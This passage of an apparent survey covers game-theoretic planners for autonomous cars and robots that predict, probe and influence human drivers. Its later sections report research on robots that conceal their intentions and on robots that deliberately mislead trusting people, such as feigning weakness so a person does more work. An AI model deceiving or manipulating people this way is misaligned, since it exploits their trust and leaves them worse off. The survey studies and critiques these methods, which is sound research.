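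The driver's best response is u_H = 1 − u_R/2, so she gives up half a unit for every unit the robot takes. The table shows what happens if she does respond this way to each of four robots.

| How the robot plans | u_R | u_H | Robot's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that she will take everything (u_H = 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Follows its part of the joint optimum | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
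| Plays the Nash equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Leads and expects her to follow | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.32 |

The robot that predicts a constant u_H is the cautious car that treats people as moving obstacles. It leaves the driver more room than she needs, and she uses some of it. The leading robot gets the highest reward for itself. When the follower has a unique best response, a leader does at least as well as in any pure Nash equilibrium, because it can choose its part of that equilibrium and get the same reward.

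The implicit derivative accounts for the difference between the last two rows. Here ∂²R_H/∂u_H² is −4 and ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R is −2, so the derivative of her response is −1/2. At the Nash equilibrium, the robot gains nothing directly by taking slightly more, but it gains because she gives way, which adds 1/3 to the slope of its reward. The leading robot therefore increases u_R to 0.8.

The driver's reward falls from −0.13 with the cautious robot to −0.32 with the leading one, a loss of about 0.2, while the robot gains only about 0.11. If both had kept to the joint optimum, taking 0.6 each, both would have received −0.20. The leading robot gets just as much as it would from full cooperation, so the entire loss from not cooperating falls on the driver.

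The robot's advantage also depends on the person responding to its plan. If she ignores the plan and takes u_H = 1, the robot's reward falls to −0.68, whereas the cautious robot would get −0.50. Leading is better than being cautious only if she responds with a probability above about 62 percent.

She might have a reason to ignore the robot. If it learns that she always takes the whole stretch, its best plan is to drop back to 0.5. She then gets −0.25, better than the −0.32 she gets by following. In the full game, a driver could hold her course for this reason, but the driver in the underactuated model never does, because she takes the robot's plan as given.

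Suppose instead that she plans like the robot and also tries to lead. Both take 0.8 and each gets −0.40, which is worse for both than following would have been.

### A driver who does not know the plan

A real driver cannot see what the robot car plans to do next. If the car plans to start moving over in half a second, the driver in the model can begin braking immediately, while a real driver has to notice the movement first. The assumption becomes less plausible as the planning horizon gets longer, but with a very short horizon the car cannot plan a whole maneuver.

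Fisac, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues gave this explanation for why their low-level planner failed to overtake even with a two-second horizon. In a further test, a simulated driver ahead of the car kept to a slow 24 meters per second. At every step, the car's planner predicted that she would accelerate as hard as she could for the next second to get out of its way. She did not, so the car had to brake abruptly and stay behind her. Replanning did not correct the mistake, because each new plan relied on the same prediction.

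They also tested the derivative of her response, which they normally left out of their hierarchical planner. When they included it, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and hit the simulated driver. The car was similarly aggressive in one version of the overtaking test. In other situations, the derivative made no difference. It also took a lot of computation, so they concluded that it was better to leave it out.

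Without the derivative, the low-level planner alternates between computing each car's best response to the other. In the merge example, a robot that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.625, then to about 0.66, and approaches the Nash equilibrium at 0.67. The robot still predicts that the driver will react to its plan, but it no longer uses her reaction to take more of the road.

The collision happened in simulation, with only one kind of simulated driver. But both versions of the car had the same reward, which suggests that some of the assertiveness comes from the follower assumption.

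### Two drivers who both expect to lead

Cars on the road aren't assigned the roles of leader and follower, so the players may disagree about who leads and compute different equilibria. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) calls this a "conflict". In its example, one car wants to change lanes in front of another. If the first car leads, it changes lanes and the second gives way. If the second leads, it carries on and the first slows down. If both plan as leaders, the first changes lanes while the second carries on, and they crash.

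*Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that leader-follower games are easier to solve than the alternatives, but that their assumptions do not always hold because the roles are ambiguous. Nash equilibria have the same problem. Sadigh and Dragan's model avoids it in theory by making the robot the leader, but has no way to make the driver accept this.

A designer could instead treat the person as the leader and the robot as the follower. According to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of the field, it is usually valid to treat human drivers as leaders, because they may have less information and slower reactions than an automated car. A robot can adapt to a person's movement within a fraction of a second, so it is better able to follow. In the merge example, this would swap the robot's and driver's values in the last row of the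 table, giving the robot −0.32 and the driver −0.20. That may be acceptable for a car whose passengers are in no hurry, but a car that always follows may wait a long time in heavy traffic.

*Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) models the driver as either a follower, who responds to the robot's current plan with some noise, or a leader, who expects the robot to respond to her. It uses this model to predict the limits of her acceleration when checking whether the robot's plan is safe. The robot then has to consider which kind of driver it has met, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the underactuated model left out.

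### Whether the cars are too assertive

Dragan's own group soon took up the complaint that these planners cut people off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, kept the follower model but changed the robot's reward. They added a penalty for inconvenience, defined as the increase in the driver's cost compared with some alternative:

penalty = λ · max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

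A larger λ makes the car more courteous. The car gets no bonus for making her better off than in the alternative, because Sun and colleagues wanted it to avoid causing her trouble rather than actively help her. They cite evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The inconvenience a robot causes a person can be measured against three alternatives: the robot wasn't there, it did everything possible to help her, or it carried on as before. The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a person wanted to turn right in front of a robot that was driving straight ahead. Under either of the first two alternatives, the robot slowed down for her. Under the third, it went first, since she would have had to slow down anyway.

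In the merge example, suppose the alternative is an empty road, where the driver's cost is zero. A courtesy weight of 0.5 then reduces the leading robot's share from 0.8 to 0.67, the same as in the Nash equilibrium, and a weight of 1.5 reduces it to 0.5. But if the alternative is for the robot to carry on as before, and it was already taking 0.8, it incurs no penalty for continuing, so a car could count as courteous just because it had been pushy from the start.

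In other simulations, the courteous car left a larger gap when it merged, or merged behind the person if they were going fast enough. It also waited for oncoming traffic before turning left. In one case it backed up to block a third car so that the person could get past, which was discourteous to the third car. Sun and colleagues recognize that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is difficult, and that the right weight on courtesy is hard to set.

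They used 153 recorded lane changes from a California highway to test whether people drive this way. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the lane changes, one with a courtesy term and one without, then used both to reproduce the other 53. The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had done. An extra term always helps to fit the training data, so the result on the held-out lane changes is more convincing. It suggests that drivers care about the trouble they cause others. If so, a model that treats them as purely selfish will mispredict some of their responses.

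Fisac and colleagues replied more generally to the charge of aggression. They argued that solving a game does not by itself make a car aggressive, because its behavior depends on the objective the designer specifies, which can include the comfort and safety of others. This is a good answer to the complaint that the robot benefits at other people's expense, but it does not address wrong predictions. In their own hard merge, the car's reward already included safety, and the car still crashed when the planner relied too much on the driver's reaction.

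Sadigh defended the approach in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), describing the influencing actions as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The user study supports the claim that the car can influence people. But its main tests measured people's speed, their position and who crossed first, so they provide little evidence about safety.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) warns that human drivers can bully overly cautious cars into giving up their right of way. It proposes that the car deter them by punishing bullying while sacrificing as little of its own reward as possible, assuming that the driver best-responds. An experiment with people supported the idea. A car probably needs to be able to refuse to yield sometimes, but punishing a driver is risky if she was distracted rather than bullying.

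### Drivers who meet the same robot many times

People may give way to an unfamiliar car but stop once they know it. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a leader-follower planner of the kind Sadigh and Dragan introduced. Each participant met the robot car 36 times: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator, while 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose what to do from a menu.

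Participants earned points for progress along the road and lost points for collisions or leaving the road. The planner used this scoring rule as its model of what they wanted. Its own reward function favored holding them back and penalized collisions, but with only a tenth of the weight that collisions had in the participants' score.

The robot slowed people down at first. By the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often than at the start, and those in the simulator got significantly further along the road. The online result held for the highway and the intersection but not for the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start. The drivers in the simulator had practiced without the robot until they reached expert scores, so the change was probably not just due to learning the controls.

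This was a severe test, because the robot's goal was almost the opposite of the participants', and Sadigh had said that the model was unsuitable for adversaries. In an ordinary merge, both sides want to get through, so the driver has less to gain from outwitting the robot. But if a company put thousands of cars with the same planner on the road, a commuter could encounter them every day and learn when they back down.

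Sagheb and colleagues responded by making the robot less predictable. They tried adding noise to its actions, rewarding it for varying its movements, and rewarding it for keeping people uncertain about whether it wanted to avoid a collision.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a planner that also models how a person's way of responding changes over repeated encounters. Twenty people drove alongside three planners: this one, a standard leader-follower planner, and the leader-follower planner with added noise. They met each planner 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

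All three planners influenced people at first, but only the new one kept influencing them. It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection but about as many as the noisy version on the highway, so longer-lasting influence did not reliably mean safer driving. Participants found the new planner harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

In a separate experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room in the path of a drone. A drone that varied how close people could get before it yielded spent less time backing away than one that always yielded at the same distance.

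These corrections conflict with the original purpose. Sadigh and Dragan wanted cars that were less opaque than the defensive ones of the time, but a car that hides its intentions to preserve its influence is more opaque. Hiding intentions also undermines the assumption that made planning easy, since a driver cannot best-respond to a plan that the robot is concealing. Sagheb and colleagues warn that unregulated influence can harm people, and that cars that repeatedly merge in front of drivers may make those drivers more aggressive.

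### Whether the learned driver is realistic

The planner must predict how people would respond to plans the robot has not yet tried. A reward function learned from ordinary driving may not predict this. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) examined a published driver model, also based on inverse reinforcement learning, after training it on recorded highway traffic. The recordings contained no collisions or road departures, but the model produced one or the other in more than 41 percent of cases. It also followed other cars in ways largely inconsistent with human behavior.

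That is a serious failure, although it concerns one replicated model and one set of recordings. Dragan's group did not expect such models to be exactly right either. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) states that a robot's assumptions about people will inevitably be wrong in practice. It compares planners that model a person as pursuing goals with planners that learn her behavior directly from data, including cases where the assumptions about her are false.

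*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares rule-based and learned models of drivers and distinguishes how well a model imitates people from how useful it is for training a robot.

In the merge example, two models can fit the same data perfectly and still lead to different plans. Suppose that in every recorded merge the other car took 0.5 and the driver took 0.75. In one model, she always takes 0.75. In another, she takes 1 − u_R/2. A robot that uses the first model will take 0.625, while one that uses the second will take 0.8. We cannot tell from the recordings which model is right, because the other car always took 0.5.

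The demonstrations used to build Sadigh's driver model have a related weakness. The other cars in the simulator followed routes computed in advance, so the person driving could not influence them. She had to behave as a follower, even though she might have driven differently around a car that could give way to her.

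## Simplifying what each side believes about the other

A robot that models a driver as responding to its plan still needs to know what the driver wants. Sadigh and Dragan's underactuated planner gave every driver the same reward parameters, although some drivers brake for a merging car and others do not. In the full game, neither player knows the other's reward parameters (θ_H for the driver, θ_R for the robot), and each may reason about what the other believes. Practical planners ignore most of these beliefs and differ in which ones they keep.

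### Cutting off the chain of beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) keeps beliefs about beliefs but stops after a fixed number of levels. Its interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state. This model can be as simple as assuming every action is equally likely, or it can include the other agent's rewards and beliefs and predict the best action given them.

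A level-0 driver has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the robot's movements as random noise, so she faces an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 robot has beliefs about the physical world and about which level-0 driver it has met, including what she wants. A level-2 robot also allows for a driver who is trying to work out what the robot wants.

The robot only needs a best response to the behavior it predicts, so it does not have to choose an equilibrium. To make that prediction, it has to solve the lower-level models. If it considers M models at each level, planning with l levels takes about as much work as solving M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, two levels take about 100 POMDPs and four take about 10,000. The problem is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, like a single POMDP, and no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon case.

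The robot also has to track what the other agent may have observed. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, two agents face two doors, with a reward of 10 behind one and a tiger that carries a penalty of 100 behind the other. Either agent can open a door or accept a penalty of 1 to listen for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. When someone opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random, and earlier growls become useless. Each agent therefore has to guess whether the other has heard enough to open a door. In Sadigh's driving example, where nothing physical is hidden, a robot that knew the driver's initial belief and how she interprets its movements could calculate what she believes later.

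An agent that cuts off the chain may fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply than it does. Adding levels does not fully solve the problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that a perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to a contradiction similar to the one in the halting problem. This may matter little with people, who took only about one and a half steps of reasoning in the laboratory games. The bottom level may cause more error, as it probably did in the cognitive hierarchy model.

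### Planning for the moment when doubt ends

Most planners ignore the driver's uncertainty. The robot then faces a POMDP in which θ_H is the only hidden variable, but even this is intractable with continuous states and actions. Some planners act on the most likely value of θ_H. Others account for every value but plan as if the robot will never learn more about θ_H.

Peters et al. developed contingency games as a compromise. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may keep walking or turn back. If the car acts on its best guess, it may hit her. If it assumes it will never learn which way she is going, both sides of the road look blocked and it brakes hard. But the car will soon see where she is going, so it can slow down a little now and prepare a separate plan for each case.

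The robot's problem is to minimize

Σ_θ b(θ) J_R(z_R^θ, z_H^θ)

where b(θ) is the probability of hypothesis θ, J_R is the robot's cost, and z_R^θ and z_H^θ are the trajectories that the robot and the person follow if θ is true. The robot's controls must be the same for every θ until the branching time t_b, when the model assumes that all doubt ends. For each θ, a separate version of the person chooses the best trajectory given the robot's plan for that case. The solver looks for a local equilibrium among all of them.

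Suppose the pedestrian has a 70 percent chance of walking on and a 30 percent chance of turning back. Stopping carries a penalty of 5 for the car. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1. The car can then pass freely if she walks on, but must brake and swerve if she turns back, which adds 4. The expected penalty for slowing down is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, less than half the penalty for stopping.

Peters et al. tested this in simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian and of overtaking on a highway, using 70 starting positions and five levels of human predictability. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed in less than 1 percent of cases. Contingency games were also more efficient than planners that assumed the uncertainty would last. This advantage depended on a good estimate of t_b, which the planner made by checking how soon the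 person's predicted movements would distinguish the hypotheses. Assuming that the uncertainty would always end after one step worked less well than this estimate, and an idealized version that knew the right time did better.

A real pedestrian might hesitate longer than the planner expects. The car can replan, but by then it may have less room to stop. Groups are also difficult. Three people with two possible intentions each require eight branches, and doubling the size of the plans takes about eight times as much computation.

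Within each plan, t_b is fixed, so the robot sees no benefit in doing something to make the answer come sooner.

### Nudging a driver to see how she reacts

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the robot a reason to find out. They added a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, which Sadigh writes in her thesis as

r_R(x_t, u_R, u_H, b_t) + λ [H(b_t) − H(b_(t+1))].

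Here b_t is the robot's belief at time t, and the entropy H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log b(θ) measures how uncertain that belief is. The weight λ determines how much reward the robot gives up for information. For each possible θ, the planner uses the response model to predict how the driver would react, then averages the results, weighted by its current belief.

In the earlier example, an attentive driver brakes for a nudging car 90 percent of the time and a distracted one 20 percent of the time. If the robot considers both equally likely, its entropy is 1 bit. A nudge can have two results:

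| Driver's reaction | Chance of this reaction | Probability that she is attentive | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 55% | 82% | 0.68 bits |
| Does not brake | 45% | 11% | 0.50 bits |

The average remaining entropy is 0.60 bits, so the nudge gains about 0.40 bits. Staying in its lane would gain the robot almost nothing, because both kinds of driver would drive much the same way. If the driver brakes, a second nudge would gain about 0.26 bits more, assuming her two reactions are independent.

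But the value of information depends on what the robot can do with it. Suppose merging is worth 2 if the driver is attentive and −10 if she is distracted, while staying in the lane is worth 0. The robot should merge only if it is at least 83 percent sure that she is attentive. One nudge can make it at most 82 percent sure, so a single nudge is worthless. If the driver brakes for two nudges in a row, the robot can be 95 percent sure, so the option to nudge twice is worth 0.61 on average. If each nudge reduces the robot's reward by 0.2, and the robot tries a second one only if the driver brakes for the first, the plan is still worth about 0.30.

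A POMDP solver would find this plan. With the bonus, the result depends on λ. If λ is 0.4, the first nudge earns a bonus of only 0.16, less than the penalty for nudging, so the robot never tries it. If λ is 1, the bonus is 0.40 and the robot nudges even when it doesn't need to change lanes. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. They claimed only that their method estimates the driver's state better, not that it solves the POMDP better.

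They tested those estimates with eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator. The robot nudged into the person's lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Participants either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. For comparison, a passive robot avoided collisions and updated its belief without probing.

The two robots' estimates of the probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing robot's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive robot's for both groups of drivers. When the probing robot learned that the driver was distracted, it returned to its lane on the highway, and at the intersection it stopped and backed up.

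The researchers knew which drivers were distracted, so this is good evidence that probing can separate two very different kinds of driver. It is weaker evidence that probing can detect subtler differences, since the study was small and the robot had only two hypotheses.

Probing can also reveal preferences that a person has no chance to express. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 meters per second but was stuck behind a robot car at 20. After 50 seconds, a passive robot's most likely value for her desired speed was 19.86, because it mistook her current speed for the speed she wanted. A probing robot's estimate was 23.56.

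Probing is most dangerous with distracted drivers, whom it is meant to detect, because they may not react in time. Sadigh reports that during the experiments, the robot's basic trade-off between safety and progress sometimes brought it dangerously close to the other car and even led to collisions. The researchers did not test whether people would accept being probed, and recognized that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. A driver who realized the robot was testing her could refuse to brake to make it give up, but the response model rules this out.

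### Letting the plan determine what information is worth

Control engineers call a problem dual control when an action both does a job and affects what the controller learns. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses this idea to avoid needing λ. Its planner builds a tree of possible futures. At each of the first few steps, it branches on sampled values of the driver's hidden parameters and her actions, then updates the robot's belief along every branch. The robot's later actions can differ between branches, so a nudge has value if it improves those actions.

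To limit computation, the planner stops branching the tree after a few steps and assumes that the robot learns nothing from its observations after that. With three samples per step, two steps give nine branches, while ten would give 59,049. Stopping early can cause the planner to underestimate the value of information. In the merge example, a tree that branched only once would show no benefit from nudging, because the benefit comes from being able to nudge twice.

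Hu and Fisac ran 100 simulated trials for each setting of each planner. Their planner balanced performance and collision avoidance better than one with a carefully tuned information bonus, and took about as long, 0.48 seconds per step. In one trial, it overtook the human driver within six seconds. The method of Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, which infers the equilibrium passively, stayed behind her for all ten seconds because it never inferred that she was willing to make room.

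These results are encouraging for the idea, but the planner was not ready for the road. Its collision rate stayed below 15 percent even with the least cautious settings, but that figure is useful only for comparing planners. Each plan also took more than twice the 0.2-second time step to compute, and about four seconds with three people.

### Probing a crowd

In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), Ji, Pan and colleagues made the information bonus fast enough to use with groups. They report that the 2016 planner needed about 0.3 seconds to plan five steps around one person, because it had to optimize that person's response to every robot plan. Ji and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how people with different personalities walk around others. Their planner took 0.075 seconds to plan ten steps with one person and 0.463 seconds with 30.

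The robot describes each personality with three numbers from a psychological model and keeps a separate belief about each person. To save time, it predicts everyone's movements from its average estimate of their personality instead of considering every possibility. It also assumes that nobody is trying to influence it.

In simulations with one to 100 people, probing reduced the error in the robot's estimates by an average of 29.2 percent and its uncertainty by 79.9 percent. Probing helped most when few people were around. With one person in a ring-shaped corridor, the robot recorded 2,029 close interactions when it probed and 82 when it did not. In a crowd of 100, people reacted to each other so often that a passive robot learned nearly as much as one that probed.

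The researchers then asked 20 adults to control one figure in a simulated crowd for 160 seconds. The robot's estimates correlated moderately (0.47) with the results of a personality questionnaire. It sorted 70 percent of the participants correctly into two broad types, while always choosing the more common type would have been right for 55 percent. So it learned something about people it had just met, but not enough to rely on for any one person. Eighty percent of participants noticed no unacceptable behavior, though the researchers had made the robot less likely to interact for this study.

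In a second test, the same participants watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personalities of highlighted figures. They were right 81.5 percent of the time when the crowd contained a probing robot and 63.9 percent when it contained a passive one. This suggests that probing draws out behavior that helps human observers judge personality too.

### Staying safe while learning

A robot can use a safety filter, which overrides the planner when the worst possible human behavior could cause a collision. Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, points out that existing filters usually assume the robot will learn nothing during an override. A car may therefore brake hard for a danger it could rule out half a second later.

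*Deception Game* (Hu, Fisac and others, 2023) treats the robot's belief as part of the state and considers the worst case for positions and beliefs together. A worst-case driver can then do harm by misleading the robot, for instance by drifting left before she cuts in from the right. The filter can allow for such deception, but it can also account for what the robot is about to learn.

The combined state has 200 dimensions. A grid with only two cells per dimension would have about 10^60 states, so the researchers trained neural networks by reinforcement learning against an adversary. They report safe and efficient driving in their experiments, but a trained network does not provide the guarantee a filter is supposed to give. Hu acknowledges that assurances are hard to get from such networks and suggests checking their decisions while the robot runs.

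### Letting a person see what the robot will do

These planners treat the person as someone to learn about, but she also has to predict the robot. The robot can make this easier by moving in a way that reveals its goal, which roboticists call legible motion.

Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups that stand side by side. If it reaches straight for the left cup, its first movements would suit either cup, and an observer might think the left one only 55 percent likely to be the target. If it first swings out to the left, the movement would be a detour on the way to the right cup. An observer who models the robot as noisily rational, and rates this movement two units worse for reaching the right cup than for reaching the left, will consider the left cup about 88 percent likely. The robot takes a slightly longer path, but the person knows sooner which cup to leave alone.

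This would also help in the earlier junction example, where a driver should go only if she is at least 77 percent sure that the robot will yield. Suppose she starts out 50 percent sure, and a robot that intends to yield is four times as likely to brake early as one that intends to go. Seeing it brake early makes her 80 percent sure, so she goes. If the robot brakes only at the last moment, she may already have stopped.

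To choose such movements, the robot needs an estimate of what the person currently believes about it. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* calls this second-order mental modeling (2019). The robot could ask her, but asking is intrusive and may be inefficient. It could instead assume an initial belief for her and update it based on what she has probably seen. The estimate will be wrong if she was looking at her phone, so a robot unsure whether a driver is paying attention is also unsure what she knows about its plans.

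### Taking advantage of trust

A robot that can predict how people interpret its actions can also mislead them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a game in which the robot knows what the person wants, but the person does not know the robot's objective, θ_R.

In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. In each round, one of them can carry up to two plates. Both get a reward of 1 for every plate that reaches the table, and carrying u plates at once costs the carrier θu². The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The robot's best plan depends on how it models her:

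| How the robot models the person | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She already knows θ_R | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| It can make her believe anything | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| She expects a low θ_R and knows the robot may bluff | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| She expects a low θ_R and trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

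A trusting person assumes that the robot is not trying to influence her. A robot that wasn't would bring a single plate only if its θ were between 1/3 and 1. When she sees one plate, she concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings the next two herself. The robot gains 0.4 from the deception, and she loses 2.

A more suspicious person realizes that bluffing gives the robot 3 − θ, while carrying everything gives it 4 − 8θ. Bluffing is therefore better for any robot whose θ is above 1/7, which makes a single plate weaker evidence that carrying is hard. This protects her if she was already fairly sure that θ_R was low. If she initially thought every value between 0 and 1.5 was equally likely, she still carries two plates.

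Trust also makes planning easier. The robot can predict how its actions will change a trusting person's belief, so it can treat that belief as part of the state and solve an ordinary MDP instead of finding an equilibrium between its bluffing and the person's suspicion. But it still has to compute how an honest robot would behave for each possible θ_R, which Losey and Sadigh say quickly becomes infeasible in large games.

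Misleading someone can occasionally help both sides. In a simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, and the person greatly underestimated how much the robot disliked effort. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the person to do more of the work. Both did better than when the robot behaved honestly. But if the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table away could leave the robot worse off than being honest.

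Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved. People put in significantly more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. Some of the extra effort may have gone into recovering from the robot's interference.

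The survey is better evidence that the robot misled people. Their agreement that it wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although keeping it upright was still one of its goals. They were about equally confident that they understood each robot.

Losey and Sadigh suggest using this in rehabilitation, where patients may do too little if a robot helps too much. A patient might welcome a robot that pretends to be weak if she agreed to this beforehand. But the same planner could make customers do work that is inconvenient for a delivery robot, and its model assumes they will keep trusting it. Like the drivers who got to know Sagheb and colleagues' car, a patient who discovers the pretense may become less cooperative, even when the robot really cannot manage alone.
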